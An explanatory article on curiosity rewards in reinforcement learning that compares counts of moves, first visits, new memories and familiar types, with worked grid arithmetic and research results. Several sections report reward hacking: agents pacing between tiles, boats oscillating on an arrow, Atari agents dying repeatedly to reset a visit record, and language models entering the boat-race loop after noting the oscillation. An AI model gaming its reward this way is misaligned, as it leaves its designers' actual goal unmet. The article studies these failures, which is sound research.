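# Curiosity rewards that count discoveries: movement, places visited, new memories and newly familiar types

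## What a curiosity reward is and what it can count

A curiosity reward is a number that a computer program generates from its own experience as an incentive to explore. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and is also called an exploration bonus or an intrinsic reward. Designers add one when the task gives too little feedback to learn from. Many curiosity rewards count discoveries. The designer decides what qualifies as a discovery, and the program receives a reward each time it makes one. A designer might count moves, places the program enters for the first time, experiences unlike anything in its memory, or kinds of thing it has become familiar with. These choices can favour quite different behaviour.

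### Agents, rewards and discounting

A reinforcement-learning program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a maze or a video game. At every step it receives an observation (such as the image on the screen), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one run, from a starting state to an end or a time limit.

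An observation does not always identify the environment's state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so a picture of a door could come from many locations. This ambiguity matters when a designer wants to count places but has only pictures.

Later rewards usually count for less. The agent is trained to get a high return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the rewards still to come, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to finish sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Curiosity rewards are discounted in the same way, so an early discovery adds more to the return than an equal discovery later.

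In many tasks the reward is zero almost everywhere. An agent in a maze may receive no reward until it reaches the exit, and a robot arm may receive none until it completes a long sequence of movements. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses both as examples of sparse reward. An agent that has never succeeded has no reward to learn from, and random actions can take a very long time to produce the first success.

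In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) built a puzzle out of ten images and a goal image, with four buttons under each of the ten. Seven of the images formed a chain towards the goal. At each of these, one button led forward, one did nothing, and two sent the player into a group of three trap images, from which the only way out led back to the start of the chain. A player who pressed buttons at random would need about 10,000 presses on average to reach the goal. Twelve human participants needed between 34 and 214 presses on their first attempt, 118 on average, although they had no sign along the way of whether they were getting closer.

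A model in which rarely seen images act as a kind of reward explained the participants' exploration better than models in which people seek surprise or uncertainty. Twelve people is a small sample, and the layout suits the strategy because lost players see the images near the goal least often. But the puzzle shows how a reward for the unfamiliar can lead a learner towards a goal it has not yet found.

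The standard way to give an agent such a reward is to add it to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

The weight β sets how much exploring is worth relative to the task. The bonus can lead an agent to spend time in unfamiliar places and give up reward it already knows how to collect, a tension researchers call the exploration–exploitation trade-off. It also changes the problem the agent is solving, because the policy that earns the most total reward may not be the one that does the task best. For this reason, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the weight to shrink over time and argues that the bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings work.

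In some experiments, the agent receives only the curiosity reward, with no task reward. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) puts such methods in a different category from bonuses added to a task reward. The term "curiosity reward" covers both uses.

### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

An observation is novel if the agent has rarely or never seen it before, and surprising if the agent predicted it badly. Learning progress is an improvement in the agent's predictions.

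Novelty and surprise are different, though people often conflate them in ordinary speech and in much of the research literature. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a missing fridge. If a room-mate has sent the fridge away for repair, the empty space in the kitchen is new to anyone coming home to it, but it surprises only someone who didn't know about the repair. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, distinguish the two by mechanism. A system has to search its memory for a match to detect novelty. Detecting surprise requires comparing what happened with what the system expected, which it can do without searching memory, even though past experience formed the expectation. Something can therefore be surprising without being novel, such as an old friend who turns up in a city where you didn't expect them.

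Measuring learning progress requires comparing the agent's predictive model before and after an update. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines it as the logarithm of the probability that the updated model assigns to an observation, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it before the update. A television showing static illustrates why this measure is useful. Hardly any frame repeats and no frame is predictable, so an agent that seeks novelty or surprise can watch indefinitely. But its predictions never improve, so its learning progress stays at zero. Hou and colleagues build their method on this difference between learning progress and novelty or surprise.

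The best choice among these rewards depends on the purpose of exploring. In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea simulated agents with six curiosity rewards in computer-generated mazes of connected rooms. They measured how quickly each agent visited every state, how accurate a model of the maze it built, and how evenly it spread its visits. Information gain, which rewards an observation by how much it changes the agent's model and is closely related to learning progress, was almost always best on the first two measures. Novelty was best for even visiting, and a combination of the two came close to the best result on all three measures. These agents could list every state and count every transition, which an agent that plays a video game from the screen cannot do, so the ranking may not hold for that kind of agent.

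A high novelty score also doesn't guarantee useful evidence. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. The agent can ask at the start whether the alarm will ever ring, or it can play with a display of random digits and colours. Over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count-based bonus they analyse skips the question and plays with the display.

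### Four things to count

The four counts are a convenient way to compare published methods, and other authors divide the field differently. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, sort methods by surprise, novelty and skill learning. Amin and colleagues classify methods by whether they use the task reward and whether they rely on a memory of what the agent has seen. "Newly familiar type" is a description, not an established technical term.

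A movement count rewards the agent for each move or unit of distance, whether or not the place is new. A first-visit count rewards the agent only the first time it enters a place or state, although many published bonuses shrink gradually with repeated visits instead of stopping after one. A new-memory count rewards the agent for an experience that resembles nothing already in its memory, so the designer also has to decide what counts as a resemblance.

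The newly-familiar-type count depends on the difference between a type and an instance. A type is a kind of thing, such as stone, and an instance is one example of it, such as a particular stone. The agent earns this reward once per type, when it has met enough distinct instances to treat the type as known. That number is the familiarity threshold, k. Meeting the same stone twice counts as one instance.

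Only the first-visit and new-memory counts measure novelty in the sense above. The movement count does not depend on the past. The newly-familiar-type count gives a reward at roughly the point where a type stops being novel. With k = 2, for example, the first stone gives no reward and the second does.

Each of these counts, except the movement count, also needs a feature function, written φ, that picks out the part of an observation that matters. If φ returns the agent's position, the agent counts places. If φ returns the class of the object in view, the agent counts kinds of object, so two stones in different places count as the same kind.

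The designer must also decide how long the record lasts. An episodic count resets at the start of each episode, so the same doorway can earn a reward in every episode, while a persistent count never resets. Barto and colleagues discuss a similar distinction that the psychologist D. E. Berlyne made for animals and people. Something is completely novel if the animal has never met it before, and novel only in the short term if the animal has met it before but not in the last few minutes.

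### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent starts at the top left of a 10-by-10 grid, and each move takes it to a neighbouring tile. Positions are written (row, column), so the start is (1,1). The grid has six stones at (1,3), (1,6), (2,8), (3,2), (3,9) and (4,5); three trees at (5,6), (7,6) and (9,2); two mushrooms at (8,8) and (10,8); and one well at (10,3).

```
      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10
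 1    @  .  S  .  .  S  .  .  .  .
 2    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  S  .  .
 3    .  S  .  .  .  .  .  .  S  .
 4    .  .  .  .  S  .  .  .  .  .
 5    .  .  .  .  .  T  .  .  .  .
 6    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 7    .  .  .  .  .  T  .  .  .  .
 8    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  M  .  .
 9    .  T  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
10    .  .  W  .  .  .  .  M  .  .
```

@ start   S stone   T tree   M mushroom   W well
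```

The agent meets a thing by stepping on its tile, and a type becomes familiar once the agent has met k = 2 distinct instances of it. For the new-memory count, we assume that every object looks different enough from the others to make a new memory, and that bare ground never makes one. The start tile counts as visited, and there is no discounting.

Here are three walks an agent could take on a grid. In the first, it moves back and forth between (1,1) and (1,2) for 40 moves. In the second, it spends 40 moves sweeping the grid row by row, alternating left to right and right to left. The third walk takes only 21 moves. It goes from (1,1) along the top to (1,6), down to (8,6), across to (8,8), down to (10,8) and back along the bottom row to (10,3).

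| Walk | Moves (movement count) | Tiles (first-visit count) | Things (new-memory count) | Familiar types (newly-familiar-type count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep | 40 | 41 | 6, all stones | 1 |
| Tour | 21 | 22 | 7 | 3 |

Pacing and the sweep tie for the most moves, and the tour has the fewest. The sweep has by far the most tiles, with the tour a distant second. The tour leads 7 to 6 on things and 3 to 1 on familiar types.

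These walks rank in the same order by things met and by familiar types, so the table alone does not show that the two counts can favour different walks. A longer sweep shows this. If the agent keeps sweeping until move 65, it reaches the second tree, at (7,6), and has then met 8 things, one more than on the tour. It still has only two familiar types, stone and tree, compared with three on the tour. The new-memory count therefore favours the longer sweep, while the newly-familiar-type count still favours the tour.

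The new-memory scores also depend heavily on the assumption about resemblance. If the agent's memory treated all objects of the same type as alike, the 40-move sweep would earn 1 for its six stones and the tour would earn 4, including 1 for the well. The well adds nothing to the tour's count of familiar types, because the grid has only one well.

The sweep covers more tiles than the tour partly because it is longer. Both enter a new tile with every move. After 21 moves, the sweep is at (3,2) and has covered 22 tiles, as many as the tour, so both walks have the same movement count and first-visit count. In those 21 moves the sweep has met only four stones, while the tour has met two stones, two trees, two mushrooms and the well.

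Pacing scores almost nothing in three of the four columns. It scores 40 under the movement count, which is the maximum for a walk of 40 moves on this grid.

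## Why rewards for movement can be collected without exploring

Pacing earned the top score under the movement count in the grid example, and agents learn to do it in practice. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) trained agents to play the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. In preliminary experiments, the agents found small cycles, such as pacing between two tiles, that earned a little movement reward at every step without advancing the game.

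### How a loop can pay more than the goal

A reward for movement doesn't depend on whether the agent has been to a place before, so an agent can walk the same loop and earn the full reward on each lap until the episode ends.

Discounting keeps the total reward from pacing forever finite. If each step earns a reward of m and the discount factor is γ, the total is m + γm + γ²m + … = m/(1 − γ). PokeRL gives a reward of 0.2 per unit of distance and uses a discount factor of 0.999, so pacing forever between neighbouring tiles earns a discounted total of 0.2/(1 − 0.999) = 200.

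In one of PokeRL's training tasks, the agent starts outside the player's front door and has to reach tall grass. Reaching the grass gives a reward of 20 and ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more movement rewards. If we count only these two rewards, n steps of pacing are worth 200 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ). This passes 20 at 106 steps, so an agent with more time than that earns more by pacing until the episode runs out than by stepping into the grass at once.

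The agent would do even better by pacing first and entering the grass at the last moment. Each step of delay adds 0.2 from pacing and lowers the value of the grass by only 0.02, from 20 to 19.98. Going straight to the grass would be the best choice only if its reward were more than 200.

A lower discount factor would reduce the value of the loop. At 0.99, endless pacing is worth only 20, the same as the grass. But a lower factor also reduces the value of distant goals. Grass 300 steps away is worth 14.8 to the agent at 0.999 and about 1 at 0.99, so a designer who wants the agent to pursue distant goals has reason to keep the factor high.

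The problem extends beyond walking. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that any bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A bonus given only once can't accumulate this way, but it may still change which route the agent prefers.

This arithmetic shows which behaviour earns more reward, but an agent in training does not compare every possible behaviour. It starts with nearly random actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more reward than expected. Random moves produce a two-tile loop almost immediately, while reaching the grass takes a long run of suitable moves. As pacing becomes more likely, the agent makes fewer of the other moves that might have led it to the grass. It can therefore settle on a loop even when reaching the goal would earn more reward.

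### The boat race

The boat-race task separates the effect of how easy a behavior is to discover from the effect of how much reward it earns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) bases the task on a fault in the video game CoastRunners. The agent moves a boat around a small square track with an arrow in the middle of each side. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. The designers want clockwise laps, which they measure with a separate score that the agent never receives. This score adds clockwise movement and subtracts counter-clockwise movement.

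A lap crosses four arrows in eight steps, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. Stepping onto one arrow and back off takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, so four repetitions also earn 4 in eight steps. Both behaviours give rewards in the same order, +2 and then −1, so discounting does not favour either. But stepping back and forth leaves the hidden score at zero, as *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) notes in its own use of the task.

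Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the race. Laps would have earned just as much, so they probably learned the shorter loop because it was easier to find.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the race. They described the board and the available actions but not the goal or the rewards. In one episode, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, fell into a two-tile loop after step 36. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48 out of roughly 50 on the hidden measure without training on the task. A model that can infer the track's purpose from its layout may therefore avoid the loop.

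Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward rose to about 22 per 50-step episode, while the hidden score ended near zero. The models found the back-and-forth loop immediately and never tried a full lap during training, so the training algorithm had no laps to reinforce. The 14-billion run stopped before it fully converged, but the pattern was the same at every size.

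### Potential-based shaping

Leike and colleagues trace the fault in the boat race to a reward that is "not potential shaped". Potential-based shaping is a way to give an agent extra rewards without making loops profitable. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. It might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from state s to state s' then earns

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

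so the agent gains when it moves to a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Suppose A has potential 1, B has potential 3 and there is no discounting. The move from A to B earns 2, the move back costs 2, and the round trip earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens on longer routes. The discounted total for three moves is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

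The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After T moves, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. On a loop, s_T = s₀, so the total is (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is exactly zero without discounting and usually small with discounting.

Individual steps around a loop can still earn shaping reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against the common claim that a loop generates none. But the discounted total depends on the start and end of the route, not on the path between them, so looping cannot raise it above what other behaviour would earn.

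Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a reward of this form never changes which policies are best. They also proved that, if the designer knows nothing further about the task, no other reward for moves between states has the same guarantee, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward. They traced several well-known faults in reward design to bonuses without this form. In one case, the designers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

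A plain movement bonus does not fit the formula. Suppose every move earns 0.2 and standing still earns nothing. Without discounting, each move would have to raise the potential by 0.2, so stepping from A to B and back would require the potential of A to be 0.4 higher than itself, which is impossible. With discounting, standing still earns (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. The potential would therefore have to be zero everywhere, and moving would earn nothing either.

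The one exception is an agent that can never stand still, for which a constant potential of −200 gives exactly 0.2 per step at a discount factor of 0.999. But as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the guarantee also requires a potential of zero in any state that ends the episode. The last step into the grass would therefore have to earn 0 − (−200) = 200 to make up for the movement rewards the agent gives up by finishing, and PokeRL lists no such reward.

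In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested how much the form of the bonus matters. Their agents had to cross a small grid to a goal through the only gap in a wall or line of lava. The agents saw only the area around them and had no memory. One group received a potential-based reward computed from the straight-line distance to the goal. Another received a one-sided bonus computed from the same distance, with a reward for getting closer and no penalty for moving away.

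Under the one-sided bonus, an agent can earn up to 0.118 by stepping back and forth between two cells, which takes six actions because it has to turn around twice. Repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 2.0 at a discount factor of 0.99, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, and the trained agents looped in almost every test episode. With the potential-based version, 17 of 20 runs learned, compared with 19 of 20 with no bonus.

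So the potential-based form avoided the damage from the one-sided bonus, but it did not make this distance measure useful. A potential based on the shortest walkable path raised average final success on the lava task from 76% without a bonus to 93%.

Even this better potential did not always prevent loops. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view on the wall task, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential looped and never learned, while every run without a bonus succeeded. They suspected that the small rewards this potential gives at every step were the cause, so they shifted the potential to reverse the sign of those rewards. Two of 10 runs still failed, for unknown reasons. The mathematical guarantee concerns which policy is best and does not ensure that training will find it.

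Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are best, so it can guide an agent towards useful behaviour earlier but can't make exploration worthwhile for its own sake. An agent trained with no task reward would have nothing to maximise. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the approach to curiosity rewards that supplement a task, where leaving the best policy unchanged is an advantage.

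A potential that depends only on the boat's position would not fix the boat race by itself either. It gives no more reward for a lap than for moving back and forth, because both end where they started. The designer would still need a task reward that counts laps.

### PokeRL's rewards and penalties

Mudireddy and Patibandla kept their movement rewards and added penalties for repetition. They divided the opening of the game into three tasks: leaving the house, reaching the grass and winning the first battle. The agent sees a small greyscale version of the screen and chooses among seven actions. Its main rewards are as follows.

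| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Movement to a new tile | 1.0 |
| Distance moved | 0.2 × distance |
| First visit to a position | 0.5 |
| Transition to a new map | 10 |
| First entry to a map in an episode | 5 |
| Reaching a large unexplored region | 2 |
| Entering tall grass | 20 |
| Starting a battle | 10 |
| Catching a Pokémon or winning the battle task | 50 |

The first row, "Movement to a new tile", is ambiguous. It could mean moving to a tile the agent has never visited, but the table lists first visits separately. It could also mean moving to any tile other than the one the agent is on. In that case, pacing earns 1.2 per step instead of 0.2, and its total exceeds the reward for the grass after 17 steps.

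An agent might also be able to collect the map reward without exploring. If every change of map gives a reward of 10, the agent could walk in and out of a door repeatedly and collect far more reward than it would by pacing. Mudireddy and Patibandla do not report such a loop, so the agent may receive this reward only once per map.

To discourage loops, they added three kinds of penalty:

- The agent loses a small amount when it has visited a position more than three times in an episode, and a larger amount after more than five visits.
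- A second check looks for repeated patterns in the last 20 actions, such as alternating between two buttons. The agent loses reward for a pattern and gets a small bonus for breaking out of it.
- A third check penalises the agent for repeatedly returning to within a short distance of somewhere it has recently been.

They also penalised pressing the same button several times in a row. Large penalties made training collapse, so they settled on values between −0.02 and −0.2. A penalty of 0.2 exactly cancels the distance reward for one tile, so with a smaller penalty, pacing still earns a small net reward unless several penalties apply at once.

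One of the corrective rewards could also encourage the agent to walk in a loop. The agent earns a tiny reward when its recent moves include at least four different actions, and walking around a square of four tiles involves moving up, down, left and right. The penalties for repeated visits would begin after a few rounds, which probably limits the looping.

Mudireddy and Patibandla compared 1,000 episodes before and after adding the loop penalties and found that the share of "loop episodes" fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one position more than 10 times or if the pattern check triggered more than 20 times. These criteria closely match the penalized behavior, so we would expect the share to fall if the agent learned to avoid the penalties. The fall does not show that the agent explored more or reached the grass more often.

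The measure also covers more than pacing, because alternating between the A and B buttons can trigger the pattern check. Before the controls on button presses, only 27.2% of the agent's actions were movements, so some of the original loop episodes may have had little to do with movement rewards. A comparison of success rates with and without the penalties would be more informative, but the paper reports only that the agent reached the grass in about 60% of episodes after 500,000 steps of training.

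A separate experiment on the grass task provides better evidence about exploration. The researchers added a "visited mask", an idea they took from a larger study of Pokémon Red. The mask shows the agent which tiles it has already visited on the current map, so it changes the agent's observations but not its rewards. Without it, the agent may be unable to tell which tiles would still earn a first-visit reward.

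After 300,000 training steps for each version, the agent averaged 34.2 different positions per episode without the mask and 48.1 with it. Steps per position fell from 4.8 without the mask to 3.1 with it. These averages imply episodes of roughly 150 to 165 steps, so a typical episode began with more than the 106 steps needed for pacing to overtake the grass.

The share of Pallet Town that the agent covered more than tripled, from 12% to 41%, while the number of positions visited rose by 41%. Both figures could be correct if many of the positions visited without the mask were outside the town, but the paper does not explain the difference.

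### Penalising cycles directly

A designer can also leave out the movement reward and only penalise repetition. In *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023) record each situation the agent meets in the current episode and the action it takes there. When the agent returns to a recorded situation, it loses 1 for the action that led it back. The penalty applies every time, so the agent loses 5 in total for an action that causes five repeats. New situations earn nothing, but they become relatively attractive because returning to familiar ones is penalised.

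The method also applies the penalty to cropped views of the agent's surroundings. Walking into a wall leaves the smallest view unchanged, which counts as a cycle. Because that view looks the same beside any similar wall, the agent can learn to avoid walking into walls without learning it separately for each one.

Wagner and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds with keys, doors and other objects. Without prior training, it learned much faster than the competing methods in three of the six environments they discuss. After 10,000 training steps in a maze with a locked door, the agent with the cycle penalty had found the goal, while an agent that used the same cropped views with a count-based bonus had not. The study used only three runs per environment, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

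The method needs a record of past situations, and its basic version stores a separate value for each distinct view. It therefore treats a red key and a blue key as unrelated, and it performed poorly in environments with many object colours. Performance improved dramatically when Wagner and colleagues made all the objects the same colour. A neural network could learn to ignore irrelevant colours, and they report promising early results with one.

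Penalties can also give an agent a reason to end the episode early. In another task, studied by Çağatan and Zhao, the agent loses 1 point per step and has to reach a goal on an island. Several of their models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode. They had probably mistaken the water for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because failing quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. Cycle penalties could create the same incentive wherever an agent can avoid further penalties by failing quickly.

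Another approach reduces the reward for visiting familiar places instead of penalizing those visits. In *Embodied Agents for Efficient Exploration and Smart Scene Description*, Bigazzi, Cornia and colleagues (2023) used several curiosity rewards to train simulated robots to explore buildings. One rewarded actions that change the robot's internal representation of what it sees. They note that this reward alone can lead a robot to repeat movements that change its view a great deal while exploring very little. They therefore divide the reward by the square root of an estimated visit count. For the same change in representation, the hundredth visit to a place earns a tenth as much as the first.

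## First visits to places: what a tile count rewards

Bigazzi and colleagues used a visit count to shrink another reward. A designer can also make the visit count the whole reward. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give two common ways to do this. Let N(s) be the number of times the agent has visited place s, including the current visit. The graded form gives a reward on every visit:

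β/√N(s)

The all-or-nothing form gives 1 on the agent's first visit to a place, when N(s) was 0 on arrival, and 0 otherwise. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call this the "salesman reward", after the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list.

With β = 1, repeated visits to a single place earn the following:

| Visit | Graded reward | Graded total so far | All-or-nothing reward | All-or-nothing total so far |
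|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 4th | 0.50 | 2.78 | 0 | 1 |
| 10th | 0.32 | 5.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 100th | 0.10 | 18.59 | 0 | 1 |

Only the all-or-nothing form is a first-visit count in the strict sense.

### Why pacing stops earning

Under the all-or-nothing form, the total reward cannot exceed the number of places. A grid of 100 tiles gives at most 100, however long the agent walks. An agent that paces between two tiles earns 2 and then nothing more.

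The graded form has no such limit, but pacing earns less and less. In the earlier grid example with β = 1, 40 moves of pacing earn 15.4, while the row-by-row sweep earns 41. The two walks tied under the movement count. The pacing agent would need about 140 moves in all to double its 15.4.

Over a very long run, the graded form stops distinguishing good exploration from bad. Viteri and colleagues show that in their alarm example, with no discounting and unlimited time, every policy's total bonus grows to infinity and its average bonus per step falls to zero. The bonus can therefore favour one policy over another only through discounting or a time limit.

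A first-visit count also doesn't cancel a movement reward the designer leaves in place. Mudireddy and Patibandla give 0.5 for a new position and 0.2 per unit of distance, so pacing for three units earns 0.6, more than the bonus for one new position.

### Resetting the count

Under an episodic count, an agent that follows one 41-tile route through the grid can earn a reward of 41 in every episode without visiting the other 59 tiles. If the count were persistent, repeating the route would earn nothing, so the agent would have to visit new tiles to earn more.

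Despite this weakness, there are good reasons to reset the count. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) illustrates one with a locked door at the end of a hallway. Suppose the agent explores the hallway thoroughly and only later finds the key. Under a persistent count, the agent no longer earns any reward in the hallway, so it has little incentive to carry the key back to the door. With a reset, it earns the same reward for visiting the hallway and the key in either order, so it is more likely to try both orders and discover that the door opens only if it gets the key first.

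This argument assumes that the agent counts the hallway as the same place with and without the key. If it counted these as different states, the hallway would be new again once the agent had the key, even without a reset.

The researchers tested episodic counts on Atari games. They divided each game's screens into tiles, read the agent's position from the game's memory, and gave a reward of 1 for each tile the agent touched for the first time in an episode. Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect a key before scoring anything. The standard algorithm A2C almost never found the key without the bonus. With the bonus, its median score over 25 runs was 3,500 points, compared with a human average of 4,367. The best agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level.

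When the researchers never reset the tile record, the agent scored nothing. They believe the rewards disappeared too quickly for the agent to learn from them. This result doesn't rule out persistent counts, because two earlier methods that kept graded counts throughout training scored 3,439 and 3,705 points on the same game, about as much as the episodic method. A graded count still rewards the agent on its second and tenth visits, so persistent counts may work only if the reward declines gradually.

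The agent also scored nothing when the researchers reset the record too often, clearing it each time the agent lost a life. Videos showed the agent repeatedly leaping to its death. Each leap earned a reward for touching some tiles, and losing the life cleared the record, so the agent could earn the reward again. Limiting rewards to first visits therefore protects against loops only if the agent can't gain from triggering the reset.

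### Learning how to search

Episodic counts can also teach an agent a way of searching that works in places it has never seen. *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2018) studied this in games where the agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go north". A coin lies at the far end of a chain of rooms. The easy games have no dead ends, while the hard games have two off each room on the path.

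They compared a cumulative bonus with an episodic one. The cumulative bonus is β/∛N, where N counts visits over the whole of training. It declines even more slowly than the square-root form, and with β = 1 the agent still earns 0.22 on the hundredth visit. The episodic bonus is β the first time the agent sees a room in an episode and zero after that.

Without a bonus, the agents failed even on simple games. The cumulative bonus helped somewhat on those but less as the games became harder, while the episodic bonus remained very useful. A likely reason is that the cumulative bonus fades during training, so the agent eventually earns almost nothing for searching. The episodic bonus gives the same reward for a thorough search in the last episode of training as in the first.

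Yuan and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.5 with the discovery bonus, so a coin worth 1 that is ten steps away adds only about 0.001 to the return. For most of the route, the agent's incentive is to find the next new room.

They then tested trained agents on unseen games, with the counting switched off and no further learning. Agents trained on 500 easy games with a path length of 10 almost perfectly solved new easy games with a path length of 30. On hard games, longer training eventually made agents worse at new ones, so the researchers used ten separate games to choose the best point in training. One of the selected agents was nearly perfect on the new hard games, although it had no memory beyond its previous command.

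To see how the agent managed this, the researchers examined pairs of consecutive commands. They found that it always tried exits in anti-clockwise order, except when it backed out of a dead end. This works like keeping one hand on the wall of a maze, and it reaches every room if the map has no loops. None of these maps had loops. The habit carries over to longer mazes of the same kind, but on a map with loops the agent could go round in circles.

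When to reset the count depends on how much the episodes have in common. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, found that episodic bonuses work best when episodes share little structure and persistent bonuses work well when they share more. If every episode has a new map, a record of the old maps helps little. Combining the two bonuses was more robust across both kinds of task.

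*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines one such combination, NovelD. This method rewards moving to a state that is more novel than the last one, but only on the first visit to that state in the episode. Novelty is judged against the whole of training.

### Rewards that depend on the past

With any first-visit count, the same move can also earn 1 at one moment and 0 at the next, and the agent may have no way to tell which it will get.

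In a hypothetical corridor of five tiles, numbered 1 to 5, an agent starts on tile 3, has six moves and sees only the number of its tile. The best plan is to walk to one end and then to the other, which visits all four remaining tiles. If the agent goes left first, it has to move left from tile 2 on the way out and right from tile 2 on the way back. A policy that always chooses the same action on the same tile can't do both, so it visits at most two new tiles.

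Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that most algorithms used with count-based rewards look for policies that depend only on the current observation, although the best policy may also depend on earlier visits. A persistent count also makes training harder, because the agent's estimates of the reward for each place go out of date as the counts rise.

They solve this by adding the counts to the agent's input, so that the reward depends only on what the agent can see and do. In the corridor, the agent would see its position and a record of which tiles it had visited. It could then go left while there are unvisited tiles on the left, and otherwise go right.

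Including the visited tiles in the agent's input makes the number of possible inputs much larger. A grid of 100 tiles has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of visited and unvisited tiles, and the agent will meet very few of them in training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expected neural networks to handle this variety better than a reward that keeps changing for reasons the agent can't see.

Their experiments mostly support this. In three mazes with no task reward, agents trained on the same count-based rewards generally explored more of the maze when their input included the counts. In a version of one maze with a goal that took 75 coordinated actions to reach, agents with no bonus never reached it. Three of the algorithms, including one with a built-in memory, came close to the best possible score only when the counts were part of the input. A network with memory could in principle learn to keep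 count itself, but it still did better when it was given the counts.

The researchers also gave trained agents a false record that marked every tile but one as visited. The agents headed for the unmarked tile, which shows that they had learned to use the record to choose where to go.

Results were more mixed on DeepSea, a grid task in which the agent has to move right at every step to reach the reward. The competing method trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. On the largest grid, its best agent scored 0.10 out of about 1, while the best agent with counts in its input scored 0.42. On a smaller grid, the competing method did better, scoring 0.95 against 0.78.

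The Atari experiments also tested whether the agent needs to see the record. In Montezuma's Revenge, removing it from the input left more runs stuck in the first room, but the runs that got out did as well as those with the record. In Seaquest, a submarine game on a single screen, removing it made almost no difference. Giving the agent the record without the reward made performance worse in both games. *Deep Curiosity Search* therefore supports using the record, which is much like PokeRL's visited mask, as a useful addition to the bonus but not as a replacement for it.

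### How much to reward a new tile

The size of the bonus matters as much as its form. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a much longer stretch of Pokémon Red than PokeRL covers. The agents had to get through a forest and a cave, defeat two gym leaders and complete several quests. This stretch is about a fifth of the game, and the researchers divided it into seven milestones.

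The agent sees recent frames of the screen, a map of nearby coordinates it has visited, the health and level of its Pokémon, and a list of completed game events. It earns 0.005 for each new coordinate in an episode and 2 for each completed event, such as winning an important battle. It also earns rewards for restoring its Pokémon's health and raising their levels.

The researchers trained one version without the coordinate reward and another with ten times as much, and repeated each experiment five times. They also recorded 30 games by skilled human players. These are the averages:

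| Player | Milestones (of 7) | Defeated the first gym leader | Coordinates visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.00 | 100% | 1,997 |
| Agent, 0.005 per coordinate | 4.19 | 99% | 4,275 |
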